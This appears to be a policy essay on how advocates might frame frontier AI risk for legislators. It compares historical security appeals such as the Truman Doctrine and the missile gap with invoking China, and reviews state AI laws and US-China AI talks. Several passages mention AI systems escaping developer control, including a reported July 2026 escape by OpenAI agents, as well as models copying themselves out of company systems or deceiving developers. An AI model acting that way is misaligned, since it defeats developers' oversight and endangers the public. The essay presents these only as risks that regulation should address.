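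The drafts of Truman's speech are better evidence that the administration meant to frighten people. Acheson passed over a draft that its writer later called too timid, and he wanted the speech to shock Congress into acting quickly. Officials also decided to talk about communism in every critical area instead of the Russians encircling Greece. Some officials objected, including the diplomat George Kennan, who disliked the open-ended promise to help free peoples, and George Elsey, a White House aide who wanted a narrower speech about rebuilding Europe.

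On 12 March 1947, Truman asked Congress for $400 million, according to the National Archives' *Truman Doctrine (1947)*. He said the United States must support free peoples who were resisting subjugation. The Senate approved the aid 67 to 23 and the House 287 to 107, according to HistoryCentral's *1947 Truman Announces Truman Plan*.

In the first poll after the speech, 56% of Americans approved of aid to Greece, with no difference between the parties. A year earlier, only 36% had approved of financial help for Britain, though that was a different request for a different country. Rosenberg thinks the aid would probably have failed without the frightening speech. She points out that the main economic aid didn't reach Greece until October, which makes the emergency look partly like a device for passing the bill. Slow administration could also explain the delay.

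Truman's officials thought that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government in China was corrupt and likely to lose its civil war with the Communists, and Truman said that helping it would be "pouring money down a rat hole". But he had just told Americans to support free peoples, and members of Congress used his own words against him, asking why that didn't include the Chinese. Support for military aid to the Nationalists rose from 32% in February 1947 to 55% in April. In 1948 Truman approved some aid anyway. Rosenberg thinks he did so to protect his programme for Europe, although other historians think that Asia had become more important to him.

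When the Communists won in 1949, Truman's opponents blamed him for losing China. According to Rosenberg's Carnegie paper, the memory of those attacks still weighed on President Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s, when he decided to stay in Vietnam.

The fear of communism also spread at home. Nine days after his speech, Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. He opposed making American Communists register with the government, but a House committee later cited his request for billions of dollars to resist communism abroad as a reason to require it. By 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy was claiming to have a list of communists in the State Department, and Acheson himself had come under suspicion.

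Republicans had already called Democrats soft on communism in the 1946 elections, before Truman's speech, so he didn't create the fear of communism on his own. Historians disagree about how much the speech changed foreign policy. The State Department's Office of the Historian credits it with turning the country towards intervention in distant conflicts, while the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that the Korean War was the real turning point.

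Truman's appeal is only partly comparable to invoking China on AI. Truman wanted money to keep communists from taking over two countries, so fear of communism was a direct reason to vote for it. Fear of China is a much less direct reason to test whether an American model will obey its makers. But both appeals can pair a very broad warning with a fairly narrow request. Truman described a danger to the whole world and asked for help for two countries, which left his critics free to demand everything else the warning seemed to require. An advocate who says that China threatens the free world, and then asks for a testing bill, leaves critics free to do the same.

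### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 with a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Democratic senators, including Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States.

The senators had some grounds for saying so, because American intelligence agencies had projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four, while the United States already had dozens.

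By then the claim had already had its political effect. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 campaign for president, and won narrowly. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap, and the White House replied that its review wasn't finished. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for money to build missiles faster. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines, and McNamara said the country's lead in warheads was bigger than it had planned or needed.

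The false alarm over a missile gap explains only part of the build-up. President Eisenhower had started the main missile programmes, and the armed forces and their suppliers wanted more missiles however many the Soviets had. But the alarm made it hard for a politician to ask for fewer. The Soviets, who were in fact behind, had reason to catch up. Historians usually count catching up among Nikita Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States.

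It is hard to tell whether Kennedy inflated the threat or honestly emphasised it. Photographs from spy planes had given Eisenhower good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he kept the flights secret for years, so his critics could sincerely believe the gap was real. Because a sincere warning can still be wrong by a factor of 100, someone who cares about honesty has to check the claim as well as her own motives.

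The missile gap is the case most like the race version of the China argument, including the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. In both, the speaker claims that a rival is ahead or soon will be, and proposes building more. Satellites eventually settled the dispute about missiles, but they can't settle one about AI models, so a mistaken belief about Chinese progress could last longer.

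Sputnik also helped supporters of federal spending on education. Rosenberg describes how the Eisenhower administration and its allies in Congress used it to pass a huge education bill, which they called the National Defense Education Act. Some supporters wanted to compete with the Soviet Union, and others wanted federal money for education for their own reasons. Both groups could vote for the bill because the country needed to spend on education to train more scientists. For advocates, this law is a more encouraging precedent than the missiles.

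### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council, which normally deals with wars, held a session on AIDS in Africa. Vice President Al Gore chaired it and argued that the epidemic was a security crisis because it threatened the institutions that hold a society together. If enough soldiers, teachers and officials died, a government might be unable to run or defend its country.

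Others took up the argument, including Peter Piot, who ran the UN's AIDS programme, and Richard Feachem, who ran the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They hoped that governments that wouldn't spend much out of compassion might spend more out of self-interest.

Much more money went to fighting AIDS after it was presented as a security threat. The Global Fund began work in 2002, and in 2003 President George W. Bush announced a five-year, $15 billion AIDS programme. *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus* (2009), a history of the security argument from 1985 to 2007 that draws on 27 interviews, concludes that the argument played a major and under-recognised role in the fight against the disease.

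However, the money had other causes. Bush presented his programme as a work of mercy, and religious groups and AIDS activists had campaigned for treatment. The price of the drugs had also fallen from more than $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars, which made treatment in poor countries realistic. Even at the UN, security never clearly became the main way of talking about AIDS.

*Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (Elbe, 2006) is the best-known account of the harm that presenting HIV/AIDS as a security threat might do. Elbe accepted that doing so could bring attention and money, but warned that it also pushes the response away from civil society and towards armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV.

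He also worried about what he called a "threat-defense" logic. Suppose a government has enough drugs for 10,000 of its 100,000 patients. It may begin with the people who are most ill if it wants to save lives, but if its aim is to protect the state, it has a reason to treat soldiers and senior officials before a farmer with the same disease. The same logic makes foreign aid depend on the donor's own interests, so the money could stop if the epidemic no longer seemed to threaten the donor.

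Elbe's last point was that calling AIDS an overwhelming threat could increase stigma. Campaigners had spent years persuading people to treat HIV as an illness like others and those who had it as patients who needed care. A public frightened of the virus may come to see the people who carry it as the threat, which could undo some of that work.

Elbe thought the dilemma had no clean solution, but that people who knew about it could still call AIDS a security issue in less dangerous ways. In another article, he argued for recognising the security side of the epidemic, partly so that the response would match its scale and partly because armies were spreading the virus and could help to stop it.

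He warned about what security language makes possible, but the worst of those outcomes did not come to dominate the American programme. By 2008 it was supporting treatment for about two million people, most of them civilians. The worst outcomes may not have dominated because the security argument was only one of several behind the programme. Religious groups and activists who wanted to treat everyone could object if the money went only to armies.

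Selgelid and Enemark warn in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* that the word "security" loses its force if people use it too loosely. One solution would be to reserve it for diseases that spread very fast, but that would exclude HIV, which spreads slowly yet caused one of the worst epidemics in modern history.

Some of Elbe's worries apply to AI, even though it has no patients. If Congress treats frontier AI as a security matter, it may give the job of testing models to defence and intelligence agencies. These agencies have skilled staff and can handle secrets, but they may also want to use the dangerous abilities they find, and outside scientists might never see the results. Chinese researchers and students, including many who work on making AI safe, are the people most likely to be treated as threats themselves.

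The AIDS case should interest advocates because, unlike the others, it involved a threat with no enemy behind it. Gore got the Security Council to discuss AIDS, but the council then tied the subject to its usual work, and its resolution that July was mostly about HIV among peacekeepers.

### Climate change and the military

Climate change doesn't have an enemy either, so campaigners have invoked the authority of the armed forces instead, hoping to reach conservatives who distrust environmentalists but respect generals.

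Teresa Myers, Matthew Nisbet and colleagues tested this approach in an experiment published in 2012. They gave Americans one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security, and asked how the article made them feel. The health article was the most likely to make people hopeful. The security article seemed to anger some of the people it was meant to persuade, those who already doubted or dismissed climate change.

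The researchers called this only a possible backfire, and they measured feelings, not support for a law. But it is plausible, because someone who thinks environmentalists exaggerate may resent them for bringing in the army to support their case.

A later experiment, by Shane Singh and Meili Swanson in 2017, compared arguments about national security, human rights and the environment. Overall, none of them changed how important people thought climate policy was, though there was some evidence that they made Republicans consider it less important. Neither experiment suggests that security arguments reliably win over sceptics.

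The argument has done a little better in Congress. Rosenberg reports that 106 members, including 11 Republicans, wrote to President Trump in 2017 asking him to recognise climate change as a threat to national security. The Republican-controlled House also kept a requirement in the annual defence bill for the Pentagon to report on which military installations climate change would affect.

That was a bipartisan success, but a small one. A government that learns the sea threatens a naval base can build a wall around it or move the ships, and neither would reduce emissions. Rosenberg also worries that focusing on military problems could draw attention away from others, such as workers' exposure to extreme heat.

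General alarm hasn't worked much better. Rosenberg says decades of frightening warnings have not produced laws to match, and cites research suggesting new names for climate change, such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", can be counterproductive. She thinks some people give up because the problem overwhelms them, roughly as the theory of fear appeals predicts when a warning offers no remedy that people believe in.

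Opponents can also respond to a warning about one threat by pointing to another. In 2023 President Biden called climate change an existential threat, and Trump attacked Biden's electric car policies as extremism that hurt American workers. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Kevin McCarthy, who had just lost the House speakership, said that Biden was wrong to call climate change the greatest threat and that he should focus on protecting Americans. An advocate who ranks loss of control above every other danger should expect opponents to reply that another danger, probably China, is greater.

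Loss of control of AI, like climate change, involves no enemy and is hard to picture. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so one law could cover most of them, whereas nearly everyone causes some emissions. The parties are also less divided on AI than on climate, and fewer people have already decided that the danger is a hoax, so a security argument may anger fewer people.

### How Rosenberg compares China and climate change

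Rosenberg thinks politicians will find China a much more tempting threat to invoke than climate change, because China is a visible rival and the parties roughly agree about it. Members of Congress introduced six times as many bills about China in 2021 as in 2013.

Her best example of invoking China to help another cause is the BUILD Act of 2018, which created an American agency to finance development in poorer countries. Ted Yoho, a Republican congressman, had first run for office to get rid of foreign aid. He changed his mind about this kind, explaining that "it is all about China". He added that other people could support the bill for humanitarian reasons if they liked. He didn't have to share those reasons, because the same loans would also compete with Chinese ones.

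The harms are also greater with China. A politician who exaggerates the threat may later have to adopt a more aggressive policy than he wanted or be accused of weakness. Foreign governments that don't want to choose between the two powers may keep their distance. And when Americans are told to fear a foreign country, some of them turn on neighbours who look as if they come from there.

Rosenberg reports that hate crimes against Asian Americans rose after Trump blamed China for COVID-19, with one research centre counting a 339% increase in 2021. In a 2023 survey, nearly a third of Asian Americans said they knew another Asian person who had been threatened or attacked since the pandemic began. These figures come from a pandemic that killed many people, and nobody has shown that talk of an AI race has a similar effect. If it does, Asian Americans would be harmed by an argument that other people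 chose to make.

Fear of China also has limits as a way to win votes. In a 2023 poll, 78% of Americans wanted their leaders to focus more on avoiding a military conflict with China, and 22% on preparing for one.

With climate change, Rosenberg sees little danger of xenophobia, or of fear pushing a politician into doing more than he intended. The main difficulty is getting anyone to act at all.

She advises politicians to describe the Chinese threat as accurately and narrowly as possible, and not to attach it to a long list of loosely related policies. That counts against using the threat to promote almost any AI bill. But she also says that linking other causes, including climate change, to China may be the most likely way to get them a hearing. Both statements can be true, and an advocate trying to pass a single bill has an obvious reason to invoke China and disregard her advice about keeping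 the threat narrow.

### Whether one remedy serves both purposes

What best explains how much these campaigns won is whether the remedy for the threat was also the remedy for the cause.

| Cause | What the threat called for | What the cause needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to Greece and Turkey | Money for governments resisting communists | The same money |
| Education after Sputnik | More scientists and engineers | Federal money for teaching and study |
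| AIDS treatment | Healthy armies and stable states | Drugs for everyone with HIV |
| Climate change | Protection for military bases | Lower emissions |

In the first two cases, a legislator who cared only about the security threat would still have voted for most of what the cause needed. With climate change, a legislator could protect military bases without cutting emissions. AIDS falls in between, because the same drugs work for soldiers and civilians, but a government that cares only about its army can stop after treating the soldiers.

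The American civil rights movement gives a closer comparison, because it used one threat to support several demands. Activists argued that segregation helped Soviet propaganda, and in 1952 the Justice Department made the same argument to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in public schools. Ending segregation by law removed the embarrassment. Economic equality did much less for America's image abroad, and opponents could describe it as close to communism. According to scholars whom Rosenberg cites, the Cold War helped the movement with the first demand and hurt it with the second. (Economic equality would have been harder to win in any case, because it would have cost more people money.)

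The missile gap shows that it isn't enough for a remedy to match the claimed threat. If the Soviets had been far ahead, building more missiles would have been an obvious response. Kennedy got the missiles, but the threat they were meant to counter barely existed.

A close fit between remedy and threat doesn't limit the harm either. Truman's remedy fitted his threat better than the remedies in the other cases fitted theirs, but his speech had some of the worst consequences. Those depended less on the fit than on how broadly he described the danger and whether frightened people could find someone nearby to blame.

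These are also famous cases, and people tend to remember campaigns that changed something. Many others must have invoked a foreign enemy and failed, and it is easier to see that two remedies matched once a bill has passed. A fairer test would be to take a large sample of bills, ask people who don't know the outcomes to judge how well the remedies matched, and then check which bills became law.

Even so, an advocate can use the idea before a meeting by asking what the legislator would vote for if he believed everything she said about China and nothing she said about losing control of AI. He would have reason to support a bill to protect models from theft, but little reason to support one to check for loss of control.

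## Other ways to present AI risk to legislators

An advocate with ten minutes to discuss an AI testing bill with a legislator doesn't have to begin with China. She could describe an AI system escaping its developers' control, demonstrate what a model can do on a laptop, or talk about something that already worries the legislator's voters. She could also ask for help protecting models from theft without mentioning a race, or explain that an AI nobody controls would threaten Beijing too.

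Advocates have tried all of these on real legislators, but nobody seems to have compared them in an experiment. (The email experiment found that China and ethics drew equal interest, but neither story was about losing control of AI.) The evidence comes from what advocates say about their own meetings and from the bills that legislators later supported.

### Briefings and demonstrations

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has tried simply explaining the danger. In 2025 it reported that its staff had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians on the risk of human extinction from AI, and that about one in three had then publicly backed its campaign. Public support is worth more than private agreement because journalists and voters can hold a politician to a public statement.

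It still isn't a vote, and ControlAI counted its own successes. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. No comparison group heard about China instead, so we can't tell whether that argument would have won over more politicians or fewer. British politicians also have less reason than American ones to fear losing a race, since Britain isn't one of the two leading countries.

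The Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington, asked for much more. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required licences for the most dangerous AI systems. Congress didn't take it up, and the group shut down in 2025 after running out of money. These outcomes are weak evidence about how well the group described the risk, because licensing was a lot to ask of Congress in 2024 however anyone described it, and the group depended on donors rather than legislators to keep going.

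Other advocates demonstrate the dangers to legislators. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports on CivAI, a nonprofit that two software engineers started after ChatGPT came out. At an event in Sacramento in May 2025, they showed legislative staff how publicly available tools could produce phishing emails, fake compromising images and false news stories about real people. One demonstration used invented reports that threats had closed polling stations on election day.

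Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat in the California Assembly, let CivAI clone his voice and image. He called the clones "strikingly accurate" and the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". An Arizona election security official gave the demonstration to officials in the state's 15 counties and said many more people were telling him, "I really get it now".

These reactions fit the theory of fear appeals. A member can easily picture a fake recording of himself, even if he can't picture how AI would hurt anyone in his district. But Lowenthal was a technology entrepreneur who already sat on the Assembly's privacy committee, and Pluribus News gives no figures on whether people who saw the demonstration later voted differently from those who didn't.

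CivAI doesn't recommend any policies. This may make it more believable, much as the veterans' caucus staffer was more persuasive than the lobbyist, but it leaves legislators to choose their own remedy, as they had already done for fake images. By that month, 25 states had laws on deepfakes in elections, more than half had laws on intimate deepfakes, and President Trump had just signed a federal law against intimate images made without consent. CivAI can't take credit for these laws, but they suggest that legislators will act on AI without a foreign enemy when they can see the harm and the victim.

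A law against deepfakes would not address a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. CivAI has a newer demonstration on biological attacks, which is much closer to frontier AI risk. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in a meeting room because the presenter is in control of the model.

### After the incidents of 2026

For years, advocates had to ask legislators to imagine an AI system escaping from its developers, but after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, advocates could cite a real case.

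Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups sent a letter to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on 16 September. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, as well as the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They began with "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers, and they didn't mention China.

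They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that would let states go further. They said national security was at stake but didn't name an enemy. They acknowledged that American laboratories were world leaders in innovation, but argued that this was no reason to let them write their own rules.

Senators from both parties were already working on a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and AI companies to owe the public a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent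 Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking such steps.

The race version of the China argument is a stronger case against the power to block a release than against any other policy short of a pause. Yet two months after the OpenAI incident, senators from both parties were discussing that power, with the Republican majority leader involved. The incident was probably not the only cause, but the other likely causes were not warnings about China either: a former Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction had gone viral, the heads of three leading companies were calling for a slower pace, and an election was coming.

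The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so advocates would have had to decide whether a federal power to stop a dangerous model was worth losing the state laws already passed.

Legislators haven't had to decide yet. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that consensus was hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation. It isn't clear whether the senators introduced their bill, and Congress hadn't passed it by early December. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the next Congress to press for rules on frontier models, but thought the current one might still restrict chip exports before its term ended.

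That comparison favours the China argument, since an incident led senators to draft a safety bill, but a measure aimed at China is closer to becoming law. However, the chip bills started much earlier, and a spy scandal helped them advance.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need some Republican senators, because most bills take 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. Advocates will therefore still need an argument that works on Republicans.

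In the House, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Her new version would make companies report more safety incidents, and would require disclosure and audits when they use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The House's new AI safety caucus plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, so some members should be prepared for the next incident.

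Incidents have drawbacks as an argument. An advocate can't time them to a vote. She often depends on companies to disclose them, and the September letter criticized companies for not being fully open. A legislator may also conclude that the company only needs to fix its test environment. Trump still called the danger a hoax after hearing about that summer's incidents.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed

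States have already passed laws on frontier AI risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest evidence that legislators can do this without being frightened of China. In the bill's findings, the legislature says that California leads the world in AI and describes the technology's potential benefits, but doesn't name a foreign rival.

California's law deals directly with loss of control. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one cause of catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, report serious incidents to the state, and explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Advocates who use the security argument would want the same protection for weights,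 and California got it without mentioning Chinese spies.

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. The bills differed mainly in what they required of companies, rather than in how Wiener described the danger. SB 53 required much less. For example, companies didn't have to be able to shut their models down. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Carnegie, and Wiener drew on their report. An advocate whose bill is failing might do better to change what it requires, or who recommends it, than to look for a more frightening pitch.

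New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. She presented it as building on California's law while the federal government failed to protect the public. Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

A plain argument about safety was enough in all three states, but all three have Democratic governors and legislatures. The same argument might not be enough in a Republican state, or in Congress, where members have more reason to think about China.

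### Harm that voters already see

Legislators already want to act on their voters' own complaints about AI. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect people from paying for data centres through their electricity bills. The bill would also change the rules for federal permits, which probably won some of those votes. Marsha Blackburn similarly led the Senate's 2025 vote against the ban on state AI laws by talking about children and artists.

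Linking AI to a concern legislators already have is probably the most reliable way to interest them in it, but a much less reliable way to get safety tests. A member who worries about electricity bills can make data centres pay for their own power, and one who worries about children can regulate chatbots. Both can then tell voters that they have dealt with AI without having required any tests.

Blocking data centres slows AI development, but crudely. It applies equally to companies that test their models carefully and companies that don't, and both can build elsewhere. It also doesn't protect advocates from talk about China, since critics have accused opponents of data centres of doing Beijing's work.

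A few politicians already connect data centres with AI risk. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, centred his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development. His win gives advocates an ally in the new Congress, but one candidate isn't enough to show that voters who dislike data centres also want a pause.

An advocate can look for the same overlap. If criminals have disabled a hospital's computers in the member's district, she could explain that a more capable model might help future attackers do more damage, and that testing the model before release would detect this. The attack then becomes an example of what her bill is meant to prevent. She would have a harder time connecting high electricity costs to the risk of a model deceiving its developers.

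### Guarding models without hurrying

An advocate who wants to mention China without invoking the race could use only the security argument. She might say, "A company that can't keep out Chinese spies can't keep out criminals either. Make the company show you that it can keep them out." This gives the legislator no reason to want American companies to go faster.

The argument has a good record in Congress, at least for chips. One proposal for the defence bill would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Rules to protect AI models have made less progress.

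Better security would also help a little with loss of control. Measures that make a model harder to steal may make it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company's computers too. But defenses against spies might not stop an AI system that the company has already given access to its systems to do its programming.

It is hard to warn legislators about China without making them think of the AI race. However careful the advocate is, a legislator can go from the warning to the need for an American lead, as Scott Bessent did in November. The advocate can make this less likely by mentioning China only as one of several possible thieves.

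### A danger to both countries

The shared-danger frame describes what many advocates actually believe, and governments have reached some agreement on it. In 2023 the United States, China and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a nonbinding statement warning of risks from the misuse of advanced AI and from problems controlling it.

In Congress, the frame has mostly accompanied very ambitious bills. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also temporarily halt some advanced models, create a new federal department, and punish some reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison. It calls for international agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad. It is still in committee, but a bill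 with those penalties would have had trouble under any frame.

Critics attacked Sanders that spring for inviting Chinese scientists to Capitol Hill, but by autumn the president was having much the same conversation.

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI under their existing trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion and that the two sides agreed to set up a special channel for major AI incidents. Trump and Xi then endorsed the plan at their Washington summit in late September. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence".

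The two countries kept competing throughout. Two Chinese ministries objected to the Commerce Department's new chip rule of 16 November, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Before the trip, Bessent had said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences while cooperating on the risks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

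So rivals can talk about a shared danger while they compete. Biden's officials also held talks on AI with China in 2024, while the chip controls were in force. The results of the new talks are less impressive. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans in military decisions would work or how anyone would check it. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was narrower, but the White House put it in writing.

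The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, and UDN reported that the two sides had agreed on the 27th. By early December, no public account of a meeting on that date seems to have appeared. The two governments may have delayed the meeting or held it without announcing it. They also haven't announced any use of the incident channel or any exchange of methods for testing models.

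In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who criticised the race argument, suggested that the two governments use the talks to discuss a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. The advocate is asking her own legislator for something similar, and an agreement between the two governments would remove the objection that only American companies have to run tests.

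For now, the dialogue mainly helps her reputation. If an opponent says that only people soft on China want to discuss AI safety with Beijing, she can reply that Trump's Treasury secretary is doing it. She shouldn't claim that Trump now supports regulation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that Trump said both leaders wanted rules, but VOA reports that he also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit in Shenzhen.

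### "But what about China?"

The legislator will probably ask about China during the meeting, whatever the advocate starts with. It is a fair question, and the advocate will do badly if she seems not to have thought about it.

Some advocates respond by asking how much harm a rule would do. It might slightly weaken America's position in the world, or it might do so much damage that America would lose a war with China. Opponents of safety tests often talk about slight harms as if they were that severe. Tests of the kind in current bills would probably reduce America's lead very little. A legislator who wants America to be stronger could do far more by letting in more foreign engineers, keeping tariffs stable, paying for chip factories and hiring more people to catch smugglers, all without giving up testing.

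This is a good answer for a testing bill. It is much weaker for a law that could keep an American model off the market for a year, and advocates of such a law should admit that. Some advocates also say that companies only pretend to worry about China. Some companies probably do, but the legislator may be worried himself and may resent being told that his concern is a lobbyist's trick.

Another answer is that a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI it can't control. The logic is sound, but it only persuades someone who already thinks loss of control is possible, so the advocate would be wise to describe a real incident first.

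An advocate can also tell a legislator that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear AI. On 14 September, according to the Los Angeles Times, China's spy chief warned that AI could put the Communist Party's hold on the country at risk. A legislator who doubts that Beijing cares about humanity can still believe that it wants to stay in power. But China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate by complaining about "fearmongering". The spy chief's warning is evidence that China might negotiate, but not that it will slow down, because a government can fear a technology and still build it as fast as it can.

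If an advocate is asking for a pause, only an agreement with China really answers the question of what China would do. Hillary Clinton said in September that the government should "come up with a plan to enlist the Chinese". Such a plan would need a way to detect cheating, and the dialogue with China doesn't seem to have reached that stage.

Mike Johnson's full answer that month suggests that even an opponent of a moratorium is open to some safety measures. After warning about China, the Speaker said that national security had to be balanced with "making sure the models are safe", and that Congress had to do both. An advocate could ask him how he plans to make sure the models are safe without testing them.

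### Saying who did what

When an advocate discusses China, small choices of words can reintroduce the idea of a race. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter said that China had "made several efforts to preserve their chip access", such as smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. A reader who worked on AI safety and generally admired the newsletter objected that the sentence treated many different people as a single opponent called China.

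Smugglers and companies, including Nvidia, had done some of these things, and the newsletter gave no evidence that the Chinese government had directed them. The reader also disliked the statement that the United States and China had been competing for chips for years. Most buyers were companies, and Google had more reason to worry about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's.

| Loose wording | More accurate wording |
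|---|---|
| China is smuggling chips. | Smugglers have got banned chips to some Chinese companies. |
| China got round the limits with weaker chips. | Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the limits, and Chinese companies bought them. |
| China is building its own chip industry. | The Chinese government is paying to build a chip industry. |

Saying that smugglers, rather than "China", smuggle chips is more accurate and only slightly longer. It may also lead a legislator to think of customs officers and chip-location checks instead of punishing a hostile government, and those measures would probably work better.

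The reader went too far in calling the whole sentence false, since the Chinese government does fund a domestic chip industry. The line between company and state is also less clear in China than in America, because the government could take over a company's models. He accepted that someone might mean this, but thought they should say so and give their reasons, because a stated reason is easier to question than one implied by the word "China".
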